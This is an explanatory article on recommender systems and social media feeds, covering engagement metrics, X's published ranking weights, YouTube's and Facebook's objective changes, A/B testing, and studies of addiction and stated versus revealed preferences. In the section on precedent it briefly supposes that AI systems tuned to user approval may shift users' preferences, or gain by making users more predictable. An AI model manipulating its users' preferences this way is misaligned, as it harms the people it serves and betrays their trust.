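# Recommender systems and social media as precedents for technology that changes preferences and social life

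## Recommender systems, feeds and the claim that they are a precedent

A recommender system is software that uses data on past behaviour to select and order items for each user, such as posts, videos, songs, products or people to date. Recommender systems fill the feeds of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X (formerly Twitter), the rows of films on Netflix and the product suggestions on Amazon. *What is algorithmic amplification and why should we care?*, a post in the AI Snake Oil newsletter, says they are probably the type of AI that most shapes what people see online. It acknowledges that they help people find relevant information, and notes that critics blame them for social division and phone addiction. Some of those critics also say that recommender systems have changed what people want and how they live together.

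### One user opens one app

Facebook's News Feed mixes posts from friends, posts from accounts the user follows and posts from strangers that the software has picked as likely to interest the user. This description comes from *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), the US District Court for the District of Columbia's judgment in an antitrust case against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Far more posts are available than users can read in one sitting, so the order strongly affects which ones they see. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds.

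A recommender system orders a feed by gathering candidate posts, estimating how likely the user is to respond to each one, and putting the posts with the highest estimates at the top. Facebook counts likes, comments and reshares as responses, while YouTube uses expected watch time. The system then uses whether the user stops at a post or scrolls past it to make later estimates.

Engagement is measured activity on a platform, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares, watch time and return visits. A company may care more about whether someone is still a contented user next year, but nobody can trace that outcome back to a single post, while that person's reaction to the post arrives within seconds. For that reason, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* treats engagement as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for goals such as loyalty and advertising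 revenue.

An algorithmic feed orders posts by predicted response and can include posts from accounts the user does not follow. A chronological feed shows only posts from followed accounts, newest first. X offers both, and in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts that each of several hundred users would see under each setting. The median post had 933 likes in the algorithmic feed and 40 in the chronological one. Entertainment accounts supplied 52% of the algorithmic posts and 42% of the chronological ones, while news organisations supplied 11% and 27%.

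The chronological feed is not a neutral baseline, though. It gives more exposure to accounts that post often, and it includes reposts from followed accounts, so a post can spread from person to person without ranking software. Twitter's feed was almost entirely chronological until 2016.

### Why time and attention bring in money

Facebook and Instagram are free to use, and Meta earns its living by auctioning places in the feed to advertisers. Its revenue from a user is roughly

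posts viewed × share of posts that are ads × average price per ad.

The industry calls the middle term "ad load". At a given ad load, the number of ads a user sees rises in proportion to the number of posts she views. In a hypothetical case where one post in five is an ad, someone who views 200 posts in half an hour sees 40 ads, and another quarter of an hour at the same pace adds 20 more. Meta could also raise the ad load, but users would then spend somewhat less time on the platform. The US District Court for the District of Columbia noted that a small group of Facebook users to whom Meta shows no ads spend 7% more time there. Attention matters as well as time, because an advertiser gains little from an ad that nobody looks at. A record of what each user responds to helps Meta choose ads she will not skip.

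Meta's advertising revenue grew from $80 million in 2009 to $161 billion in 2024. European regulators require it to offer ad-free versions for a monthly fee of a few euros, but fewer than 0.01% of users have chosen them. Rival platforms have the same incentive to hold users' attention so they can sell advertising. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Wins FTC Antitrust Trial Over Instagram, WhatsApp Deals* reports that Meta called witnesses from Reddit, X, TikTok and Pinterest to explain how their products compete with Meta's for users' time and attention and "thus for advertising dollars".

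### From shared ratings to chatbots

Collaborative filtering, the oldest technique in the field, uses many people's judgements to predict one person's. In *Recommender systems*, Jannach, Pu and colleagues trace it to Tapestry, an experimental mail system of 1992 whose users could write filtering rules that drew on other people's opinions. In *GroupLens*, Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues (1994) automated the idea for Usenet, a worldwide bulletin board with more than 8,000 discussion groups.

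GroupLens readers rated articles from 1 to 5. For each pair of readers, the software calculated a correlation, a number between −1 and +1 that measures how closely their past ratings agreed. In the worked example, a reader called Ken has a correlation of +1 with Meg, 0 with Nan and a negative one with Lee. Meg gives a new article a high rating and Lee gives it a low one. Both ratings raise the software's prediction of Ken's rating, because he tends to like what Meg likes and what Lee doesn't. A rating from Nan would not affect the prediction.

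All this assumes, as Resnick's team wrote, that people's preferences for most kinds of articles are "likely to be fairly stable over time". Critics later charged, in effect, that recommender systems themselves upset that stability. The team also wondered whether readers who saw only what like-minded people recommended would split the "global village" into tribes. Their software already recorded how many seconds a reader spent on each article, but did not use the figure in its predictions.

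Later systems did use such figures. Amazon was among the first companies to adopt recommendations on a large scale, and from 2006 to 2009 Netflix ran a contest, with a $1 million prize, for better predictions of customers' film ratings. Since then, as Jannach and colleagues observe, the data have come more often from behaviour than from ratings. This changes what the software learns about a person. Economists use the term revealed preference for what a person's choices suggest she wants. Her reflective preference is what she says she wants when asked to think about it, and a considered rating is closer to that than a click is.

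Facebook launched News Feed on 5 September 2006. Until then, users had to visit their friends' profiles one at a time to find out what was new. In a statement that week, Facebook (2006) described the feature as a "constantly updating list of news stories about their friends", personalised to each user, and announced extra privacy controls. Ingram (2016), in *How Facebook’s Most Hated Feature Became the Future of the Company*, recounts that Facebook then had about 10 million users, that a protest group against the feed drew more than a million members, and that about a tenth of users threatened to leave or boycott the site. Ten years later, more than 1.5 billion people used the feed every day. The vast majority of them had never known Facebook without it, so this growth does not show that people learned to want what they had hated.

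In 2009 Facebook added the Like button, which gave the company an easily collected signal of how users reacted to each post. Later feeds did not depend on a user's friends. TikTok launched in the United States in 2018 with its For You page, a stream of short videos that software picks from the whole platform by predicted interest. Users spend more than 70% of their time on the app on that page. Meta copied the format as Reels, on Instagram in 2020 and on Facebook in 2021. By January 2025, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia, Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook, and 7% of their time on Instagram, viewing content from friends.

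Better recommendation software was only one of six causes the judge listed for this shift. The others were smartphones, faster and cheaper mobile data, outdated friend lists, competition from TikTok and a growing reluctance to post in public. He was deciding which companies compete with Meta, so he did not need to work out how much each cause contributed. The usage figures come from Meta's own records and are good evidence of how people spend their time, but much weaker evidence of how the algorithm affected them.

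Chatbots became widely used after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A recommender system picks from items that already exist, whereas a chatbot composes a new reply for each user. The two are tuned in similar ways, since developers adjust chatbots partly using people's ratings of their replies.

### The claim of precedent

The claim is that companies tuned recommender systems to user behaviour, that these systems then changed the behaviour, and that newer AI tuned to what users do or approve of may change people in the same way. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, a talk by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, makes a modest form of the claim about recommender systems: user preferences change, and recommender systems will affect them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the co-authors, has argued for a stronger form, in which a system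 can gain by making its users easier to predict. Doubters reply that people and platforms shaped each other, so blaming the software alone misdescribes what happened. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay takes this view of YouTube's alleged "rabbit holes". Doubters also argue that talking with a chatbot differs too much from scrolling through a feed for the history of feeds to reveal much about chatbots.

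### Four meanings of "it changed people"

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "changed", which covers changes in tastes, beliefs, habits and opportunities.

A person's taste has changed if she wants something different even though her information and options are the same. The research literature calls this a preference shift. An example is someone who used to prefer a film to an evening of short clips and now prefers the clips when both are available. A change in beliefs can alter what a person does without changing her preferences. A user who watches many videos of burglaries may conclude that crime is rising and buy a better lock, but she wanted to be safe all along.

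Habits are things people do with little thought, such as reaching for the phone at a red light. A habit can grow stronger while a person's taste for the activity fades, and people complain about apps they open every day but do not enjoy.

Opportunities are the options a person has, which on Facebook and Instagram include seeing friends' posts. The US District Court for the District of Columbia quoted an internal Meta document which warned that Instagram was running out of posts by friends and family to show its users. A user who still wants to see her friends' holiday pictures will spend less time on them if her friends have stopped posting them. The low shares of time spent on friends' content could therefore occur whether users' tastes have changed a lot or not at all.

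The four call for different remedies, so it helps to distinguish them. Accurate information may correct a belief and a time limit may weaken a habit, but neither will bring back friends who have stopped posting.

One kind of change often leads to another. When Gauthier and colleagues moved users of X from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one, some of them began to follow new accounts. Posts from those accounts then appeared in their chronological feeds too, so a few weeks of algorithmic ranking had changed what the unranked feed offered. The same users' answers to some political questions also shifted. A survey answer about which issues matter most can reflect a new taste or a new belief, and the answer alone doesn't show which.

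### How researchers tell cause from coincidence

Comparing people who use an algorithmic feed with people who do not is a poor way to measure the feed's effects, because the two groups differ to begin with. On X, users who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older than the rest, used the platform more often and were more likely to have attended college (63% compared with 56%). Any of these differences could be mistaken for an effect of the feed.

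A randomised experiment removes the problem. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier's team randomly assigned active American users of X to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks; 4,965 people completed the study. With groups that large, random assignment spreads age, education and other traits roughly evenly, including traits that nobody measured. If the groups differ at the end by too much for chance to explain, the feed very probably caused the difference.

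About 85% of the participants in the X experiment said that they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Dropping the others from the analysis could bring back the bias that random assignment had removed, because people who comply may differ from those who do not. Researchers therefore often report an intention-to-treat effect, which is the difference between the groups as randomly assigned, whether or not everyone complied. This tends to understate a treatment's effect on the people who actually receive it. If a drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points and only 80 of every 100 patients assigned to it take it, the intention-to-treat effect is 8 points. In the X experiment, separate estimates for the participants who complied were very similar to the intention-to-treat effects.

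Effects on different outcomes are usually compared in standard deviations (s.d.), which measure how widely a quantity is spread in a population. When values follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people lie within one s.d. of the average. Among participants who had been on the chronological feed, assignment to the algorithmic one raised engagement by 0.14 s.d., enough to move a person on a bell curve from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. The 95% confidence interval, which allows for chance, ran from 0.03 to 0.25 s.d., so the effect could be very small or nearly twice the central estimate. Of those assigned to the algorithmic feed, 82% said they used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

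When researchers cannot run an experiment, a natural experiment can partly replace it. An event unrelated to users' own choices gives some people access to a technology, or takes it away, and researchers compare what happens with and without it. The evidence in the FTC's case against Meta included a Meta outage in 2021, a YouTube outage in 2018, India's ban on TikTok and a shutdown of TikTok in the United States. People turned to YouTube and TikTok when Facebook or Instagram was unavailable, according to the law firm Weil's *FTC Loses Challenge to Meta’s Instagram and WhatsApp Deals* (2025).

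An outage that lasts hours can show which app people turn to next, but it is too short to show whether their tastes have changed. A national ban lasts long enough to show this, and it affects everyone at once, unlike an experiment on a few thousand scattered volunteers. But other things also change during a ban. India banned TikTok in June 2020, a few months into the Covid-19 pandemic, so any comparison of Indian social life before and after the ban has to separate the effects of losing TikTok from those of the pandemic.

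## Engagement: what a feed is built to maximise

Engagement is the user activity that a platform can measure. It differs from satisfaction, usefulness and revenue. Satisfaction is how the user feels about a visit, which a company usually has to ask her about. Usefulness is how much the visit helped her, whether or not she enjoyed it. Revenue is what advertisers paid to reach her.

Engagement, revenue and usefulness to the user often rise together, so they are easy to confuse, but engagement and revenue can also rise when an app is less useful. Suppose a woman opens a video app to learn how to fix a dripping tap. If the first video shows her how, she leaves after three minutes and fixes it. If the first four videos are useless, she stays for half an hour and sees more ads, which raises engagement and revenue, but she leaves annoyed.

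Engagement and revenue can diverge too. After X's software ranks the posts in a user's feed, it identifies those that advertisers would be willing to appear beside and reorders the feed so that ads appear only next to them. The final order therefore departs from the engagement ranking to protect advertising income.

Platforms do collect some evidence of satisfaction, through surveys and controls such as "See less often" buttons. According to *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025), people rarely use the controls, which often have little effect, and such signals are too sparse to have much influence compared with clicks and likes. The paper describes a system that lets people type what they want to see, estimates how well each item fits the request, and adds that estimate to the usual engagement score. In a trial with only 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, people felt more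 satisfied and more in control, and engagement did not fall.

### How X assembles a feed

X has published more of its ranking software than its rivals have. It released part of the code in 2023, when it was still called Twitter. In January 2026 it released a new version built around a transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots) adapted from xAI's Grok. On 13 August 2026 it added the numbers that set the ranking, the filters and the code that trains the model. The codebase grew to 10 to 15 times its former size, according to a TechCrunch report carried in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

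Most of the detail below comes from two readings of the August code. Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like", 2026) is a Russian-language news report. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* is an unsigned blog post based on an AI-assisted review of the code. They agree on the main numbers.

When a user opens the "For You" feed, the software first gathers posts to rank. One component fetches recent posts from accounts she follows, and others search the rest of the platform for posts by strangers. A component called Phoenix turns the user's history and each post into lists of numbers and uses them to find posts that look promising for her. This narrows millions of posts to a few thousand. The software then discards duplicates, posts she has already seen, posts from accounts she has blocked or muted, and posts containing words she has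 muted.

For each remaining post, Phoenix then makes about sixty separate estimates of what this user will do. These include the chance that she will like the post, reply to it, repost it, copy its link, report it, or follow or mute its author, and the number of seconds she will look at it. A post gets the same estimates regardless of which other posts are in the batch.

The software then combines the estimates into a single score, as the next part of this section explains, and adjusts it. If an author has posted several times, the second post keeps 62.5% of its score and the third about 44%, and no post keeps less than 25%. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75% of their score. Another step spaces out similar posts. To give newcomers a chance, X can also lift one post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth or sixteenth place.

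Fifty posts remain, and the feed shows 35 of them. The other 15 are spares, because a final filter removes posts that X's systems have labelled as spam, malicious links or abuse, among other things. The filter is stricter for posts from authors the user doesn't follow, so an author's followers may still see a post that X no longer recommends to anyone else. This may explain why some authors still get responses from their regular readers but stop gaining new ones.

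Finally, the platform logs what the user does and uses the record to retrain the model. If Phoenix gave a post a 4% chance of a reply, training slightly raises the estimate for similar posts and similar users if she replied, and lowers it if she scrolled past. The record contains no direct evidence of how she would have responded to the thousands of posts she wasn't shown, though the place that X reserves for newcomers partly makes up for this.

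### The weighted sum

X multiplies each predicted probability by a fixed number, called a weight, and adds up the results:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability)

According to Carroll and colleagues, most large recommender systems use some version of this formula. The weights reflect how much the company values each kind of response relative to the others.

In 2023 Twitter gave a like a weight of 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. A simplified example with two hypothetical posts counts only likes and replies. The user has a 10% chance of liking post A, a pleasant photograph, and a 1% chance of replying to it. She has a 4% chance of liking post B, a provocative opinion, and a 5% chance of replying.

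- Post A: (0.5 × 0.10) + (13.5 × 0.01) = 0.185
- Post B: (0.5 × 0.04) + (13.5 × 0.05) = 0.695

Post B goes higher in the feed, although she is less than half as likely to like it. With these probabilities, B ranks above A whenever the weight on a reply exceeds 0.75, which is one and a half times the weight on a like. Twitter could have put A first by lowering the weight on replies below that, without changing its predictions.

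The weights of August 2026 include the following, in Antipov's account.

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Clicking on an external link | 0.2 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Choosing "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
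| Reporting the post | −234 |

With these numbers A scores 0.10 and B scores 0.27, so B still ranks first, but by a smaller margin. If B is offensive enough that this user has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting it, its score drops by 0.234 to 0.036, and A ranks first.

Within a day of the report weight's publication, people began to write that one report cancels out 468 likes, because the weight for a report (234) is 468 times the size of the weight for a like (0.5). On 14 August, X's developers added a note explaining that the formula uses the chance that a particular viewer will report or like the post, not the number of reports or likes. The chance of a report is on average more than a thousand times smaller than the chance of a like, so reports would hardly affect the score without a very large weight.

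The 2023 code apparently did not predict whether a user would pause on a post. The Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed this in its analysis, because people cannot help staring at some things they would never choose to endorse. The 2026 formula does count viewing time, giving each predicted second a weight of 0.004. At that weight, 25 seconds of predicted viewing adds as much as a 20% chance of a like. JOPR warns that this ratio may differ in practice because of how the model scales its estimates.

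In notes on the new system quoted by the AI newsletter helloai, X says it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature". The claim is about how the model makes its predictions. The company still decides what the feed is for by setting the weights on those predictions.

### The trouble with replies

Critics have focused on the reply weight. Mint's *Not impressed with a political post on X?* describes a study of 715 American users in September and October 2024 in which replies made up only 6.8% of interactions but had an outsized influence on what people saw next. People often reply to posts that anger them. The model learns to predict those replies, and a high reply weight moves the posts up the feed. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes the problem as mistaking outrage for interest. The study observed users without varying the weight, so it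 does not show how much calmer the feed would be if replies counted for less.

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, answered that the finding was out of date. In a post on 18 August 2026, which appears in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, he agreed that the reply predictor had been the largest source of ragebait (posts that provoke people in order to get a response). He said that X had since given replies to friends' posts "a 15x boost" and that ragebait had fallen sharply.

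JOPR's reading of the code gives a different figure. When two people follow each other and the post is an original one, X adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, which makes it 20, or four times the usual weight. Bier may have had the added 15 in mind. Either way, the reply weight on strangers' posts is unchanged, so an infuriating post by a stranger scores the same as before. It ranks lower only if a friend has posted something that the user is likely to answer. Bier provided no independent measurement of the effect.

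None of the listed weights is for political content, but the formula can still favour some of it. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) found that X's algorithmic feed in November 2024 contained more toxic, polarising and right-leaning posts than its chronological feed.

The published code is limited evidence of how X's live feed works. X has withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, to avoid helping spammers, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. Outside researchers reviewed the code before its release, but reviewing it does not confirm that the live service runs it. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Elon Musk promised to invite outsiders to check this once X had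 opened its whole codebase. The probabilities in the formula come from a model trained on private data, so a reader of the code can see how much weight the formula gives a predicted reply but not which posts the live model predicts people will reply to.

### The slower optimiser

Carroll and colleagues say that platforms typically choose the weights with A/B tests, which are randomised experiments that a company runs on its own users. Staff might raise the reply weight from 5 to 6 for a million people, leave it at 5 for another million, and compare the groups a few weeks later. They can compare outcomes that nobody could trace to a single post, a common one being retention, the share of users who are still coming back. If retention rises, the company applies the new weight to everyone and staff test another change.

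This makes A/B testing a second optimiser, alongside the ranking model. The model uses fixed weights to order one user's feed in a moment, while testing changes those weights over months, based on how whole groups of people behave. Testing also covers many features outside the ranking formula, such as the wording of notifications and whether the next video plays automatically. Reinforcement learning, which trains software on the long-run results of its choices, could in principle do part of this work.

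Large platforms can detect very small effects this way. Suppose a company tests a change on a million users and compares them with a million who don't get it. After a month, 60.2% of the first group and 60.0% of the second are still active. Chance alone typically produces a gap of about 0.07 percentage points between groups of that size, so a gap of 0.2 is unlikely to be an accident, and the company would keep the change. Thirty such changes would raise retention to 66% if their effects added up, and nobody would need to know why any of them worked. A feed that shows people more of their friends' posts and a notification that makes them anxious could both raise retention, and a team that looked only at retention would keep both.

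Tests of this kind can miss problems with a feed. A month-long test won't detect that people tire of the feed after a year. Retention can also come from habit rather than enjoyment. And because the two groups share a platform, if a change leads people in one group to post less, their friends in the other group also see fewer posts, so the comparison understates the damage.

### YouTube gives up clicks for watch time

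A company can also replace its objective. In its early years YouTube recommended videos largely by how many clicks they got. A misleading title or thumbnail could attract clicks, which counted in full even if viewers left ten seconds later. In 2012 YouTube changed its recommendations to prioritise watch time, and later that year it did the same for its search results.

The difference shows up in a small calculation. The watch time to expect from recommending a video is

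chance of a click × average time watched after a click.

If 10% of people shown a video with a lurid thumbnail click on it and stop watching after an average of 30 seconds, each recommendation yields an average of three seconds of viewing. A plain-looking lecture that 4% click on and watch for an average of five minutes yields twelve seconds. Changing the ranking from clicks to watch time would therefore move the lecture above the lurid video.

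Cristos Goodrow, the engineer in charge of recommendations, wrote in 2021 that views fell by 20% as soon as the change took effect. YouTube kept the change anyway because it had come to see a view as poor evidence that the viewer had got anything from the video. It also set a target of a billion hours watched a day, which it reached in 2016.

A company with an engagement objective will sometimes accept a steep fall in one kind of engagement to get more of another. Watch time was a better measure than clicks because it rewarded misleading thumbnails less, but it favoured longer videos. A one-minute video on how to mend a tap earns less watch time than a ten-minute one. YouTube later began asking a sample of viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counted watch time as "valued" only when the viewer gave four or five stars, and trained a model to predict the ratings of people who had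 not answered.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook was changing the goal of its News Feed from showing relevant content to encouraging "meaningful social interactions", chiefly among friends and family. He presented the change as good for users' well-being and said he expected people to spend less time on the site. According to internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* described in 2021, Facebook also had another motive. People had been commenting and posting less during 2017, and staff worried that they might eventually stop using the site.

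The documents set out a points system. A like earned one point. A reaction such as the heart or the angry face earned five, and so did a reshare with no text added. A substantial comment, whether kind or furious, earned 30, as did a reshare with a message. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to how closely the two people were connected.

Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook later that year that the new system rewarded divisive material. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that white people supposedly say, which had drawn thousands of comments while gentler articles did poorly. Political parties in several European countries made similar complaints to the company. A Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%, and blamed the algorithm.

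These accounts call for some caution. A publisher that has lost traffic or a party that has become more hostile has an interest in blaming Facebook, and nobody could observe what would have happened in Poland under the old feed. Facebook replied that partisan divisions were growing long before it changed its ranking. Still, the complaints came from both publishers and parties, and they were consistent with what the points system rewarded.

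Firmer evidence comes from September 2020, when Facebook cut the weight of the angry-face reaction in its feed ranking to zero. According to documents that the *Washington Post* reported in 2021, Facebook's data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were as active as before. For that reaction at least, the earlier weighting had made the feed worse without measurably increasing engagement.

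### Creators learn the formula

A ranking formula chooses among existing posts, but it also affects which posts people make. The pipeline leaves out this second effect, which BuzzFeed and the Polish party illustrate. Anyone who wants an audience can try several kinds of post, see which ones spread and make more of those. They can do this without reading any code, and Facebook had not published its point values in 2018.

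Publishing a feed's code speeds up efforts to work out what gets a post seen. In January 2026, users took X's new code apart within days, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). After the August release, Houghton (2026), in *X Opens Algorithm*, advised musicians on native video, "reply loops" and penalties on links, and Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, advised marketers. These articles show what advice creators were given, but nobody has yet measured how far they acted on it.

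Some of the advice is poorly supported. In the weights that Antipov lists, a predicted click on an external link slightly raises a post's score. Posts with links may still do badly because readers who follow them leave X and are not there to reply.

Twitter's 2023 release produced contradictory readings. CSMaP, New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, repeated a formula in which a reply was worth 27 reposts, probably from a version of the file that Twitter soon replaced. *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm*, a blog's collection of early reactions, includes a list that gives likes a boost of 30 and replies a boost of 1, but the list seems to describe a different component. Depending on which reading they believed, creators would have either sought likes or started arguments to attract replies.

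In economics, Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Replies are decent evidence of interest, but they become much weaker evidence once thousands of accounts have learned to attract them by ending every post with a question or an insult. The platform then has to change its formula again. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted that platforms adjust their weights frequently.

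X has also tried to make the formula harder to exploit. It counts a negative reaction for ranking only when the post reached the person through the home feed. If a group of people share a link to a post in a chat and all report it, their reports should therefore not affect its ranking.

Most A/B tests also fail to measure how creators adapt. A creator with an audience of millions won't change her style just because X is testing a new ranking weight on a small fraction of them. She changes it after the launch, when the weight applies to everyone, and the supply of posts then shifts for all users, including those who read only the chronological feed.

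### A long session that the user is glad of

A man sits down one afternoon to watch a video about how medieval masons built bridges. YouTube suggests more, and three hours later he has watched nine, knows what a cofferdam is and considers the afternoon well spent. Another man also spends three hours on YouTube, watching clips he can barely remember, and wishes he had gone out. If both men watched, clicked and liked the same amount, their engagement was the same.

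"Engagement" here covers both afternoons. If it covered only the second, it would be another name for wasted time, and the claim that feeds which maximise engagement harm people would be true by definition. With the neutral meaning, evidence can support or undermine that claim. A critic has to show that the feed favours regretted hours over welcome ones, or that it crowds out something the person would have valued more. The man with the bridges gives no grounds for the first complaint. He may not know whether the second applies to him, because he can't compare his afternoon with the walk he did not take.

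A company would need information beyond the activity log to tell the two men apart. YouTube's star ratings are one attempt to collect it, and X's code has a place for a survey at the twelfth position in the feed. Return visits are a poorer guide, since both men may come back next Sunday, one because he enjoyed himself and the other out of habit.

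## What people click and what they say they want

Two people can watch three hours of videos about medieval bridges and leave identical activity logs, even if one enjoyed the videos and the other regretted the time. Companies that rank by engagement can defend treating them alike by arguing that people generally choose what is good for them, and that their clicks, likes and viewing time record those choices. By this argument, a feed that maximises those signals serves its users.

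The argument treats people's revealed preferences, which are inferred from their choices, as a guide to their reflective preferences, which they give when asked to think. Researchers usually measure reflective preferences with surveys and call the answers stated preferences. Surveys are an imperfect measure because people can answer them with as little thought as they give to liking a post.

### Do people choose what is good for them?

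In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) look back at an experiment they ran in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults. Participants installed an app that timed their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, about 42% did not want to change how much time they spent on their phones, and about 40% wanted to cut it by more than a fifth.

The three economists treat addiction as a combination of habit formation, in which use today increases use later, and self-control problems, in which people plan to cut down and then fail to. They tested for each separately.

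To test whether social media use is habit-forming, researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 39%, or 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments ended, the group was still spending 12 minutes a day less on social media than the control group.

To test for self-control problems, researchers let a randomly chosen group set daily time limits, which took effect the next day and blocked an app once its time ran out. Participants didn't have to set limits and weren't paid to, but 89% did, and use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. They were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks, which people without self-control problems would have no reason to do.

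Allcott and colleagues then fitted an economic model to the results. It attributes 31% of the participants' social media use, or 48 minutes a day, to self-control problems made worse by habit. The figure is under 10 minutes for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. The time limits reduced use by only about half of that 31%, so the estimate depends partly on the model's assumptions. The participants were volunteers, and the researchers guided them through setting their limits, which probably made the limits more effective. But adjusting the sample to match the American population raises the estimate. The experiment took place before short-video feeds had spread to most platforms.

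The first premise is therefore false for a substantial part of the time people spend on social media, but that doesn't mean they would be better off without it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs American users roughly $20 billion a year. Estimates of the value Americans get from a single platform range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. The participants who were paid to cut down reported slightly higher well-being (0.09 standard deviations), mainly because they could concentrate better. Their happiness, depression and anxiety did not change significantly.

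### A host who keeps refilling the bowl

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that a platform could harm its users by inferring what they want from what they do, even if it had no interest in advertising and wanted only to make them better off. They compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has finished a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

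In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a deliberate self. If a post appeals to the impulsive self, the user continues to the next post before the deliberate self can intervene. Otherwise, the deliberate self decides whether to stay. It also decides whether to open the app, taking into account the risk of getting stuck there.

The outcome depends on four quantities:

- *v* is the average value of a post to the deliberate self.
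- *W* is what she would gain by spending the same time on something else.
- *q* is the chance, after each post, that the deliberate self still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that a post hooks the impulsive self, which the paper calls its "moreishness".

On average the user sees 1/(1 − *q*) posts while the deliberate self is still interested, and then another *p*/(1 − *p*) that do nothing for her but take up her time. This gives

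session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

Moreishness lengthens the session and reduces the benefit. In a hypothetical case with *v* = 1.5, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.9, only *p* varies:

| Moreishness (*p*) | Posts viewed per visit | Net benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

At a moreishness of 0.9 she would view 19 posts and end up 4 worse off, so she doesn't open the app. If a platform kept making its posts more moreish, her engagement would rise steadily to 15 posts, where her net benefit reaches zero, and then drop to nothing as she quit "cold turkey".

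An A/B test that measured only session length would not reveal this problem. If the platform instead offered posts that had no moreishness but held her deliberate interest for longer (a *q* of about 0.93), she would also view 14 posts per visit, but her benefit would be 7 instead of 1.

Engagement can be misleading even when users never act on impulse. For example, a ten-minute video on mending a tap earns more watch time than a one-minute video on the same repair. So even if both premises of the argument for engagement ranking are true, its conclusion may not follow.

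But engagement ranking can still serve users well in the model. If no post is very moreish and all posts are about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit, just as a host can safely keep refilling a bowl of salad. Some posts are moreish because they are good, and removing them would make the feed worse.

The model treats the deliberate self's preferences as the person's real ones, though someone who planned to read about economics and spent a happy hour on football clips might reasonably decide that the plan was too strict. It also assumes that users can predict how long they will get stuck, but in *Digital Addiction* (2022), the original paper on the phone experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song found that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems. Such a user could keep opening an app that leaves her worse off, and the platform would never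 see the sudden drop in use. The model also holds preferences fixed, so it cannot show whether a feed changes them.

### Which clicks record a choice?

The second premise is that engagement records what people choose. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* by asking people about individual tweets. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each person, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated the tweets in random order, answering questions that included what emotions the author was expressing, how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

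The tweets the algorithm picked expressed more anger than the chronological ones (by 0.47 s.d.), and were more partisan and more hostile towards political opponents (by 0.24 s.d. each). They left readers feeling worse about the other political side (by 0.17 s.d.). Readers also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also happier.

Twitter's own experiments had found that its algorithmic feed kept people on the site for longer. But participants wanted the algorithm's tweets only slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, and they wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18. The participants came from a crowd-working site and were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. They also had to judge every tweet, including ones they might normally have scrolled past.

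*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examines which kinds of engagement might cause the mismatch. This study of 715 X users, which drew attention to the reply weight, compared the personal values participants reported, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values a language model detected in posts.

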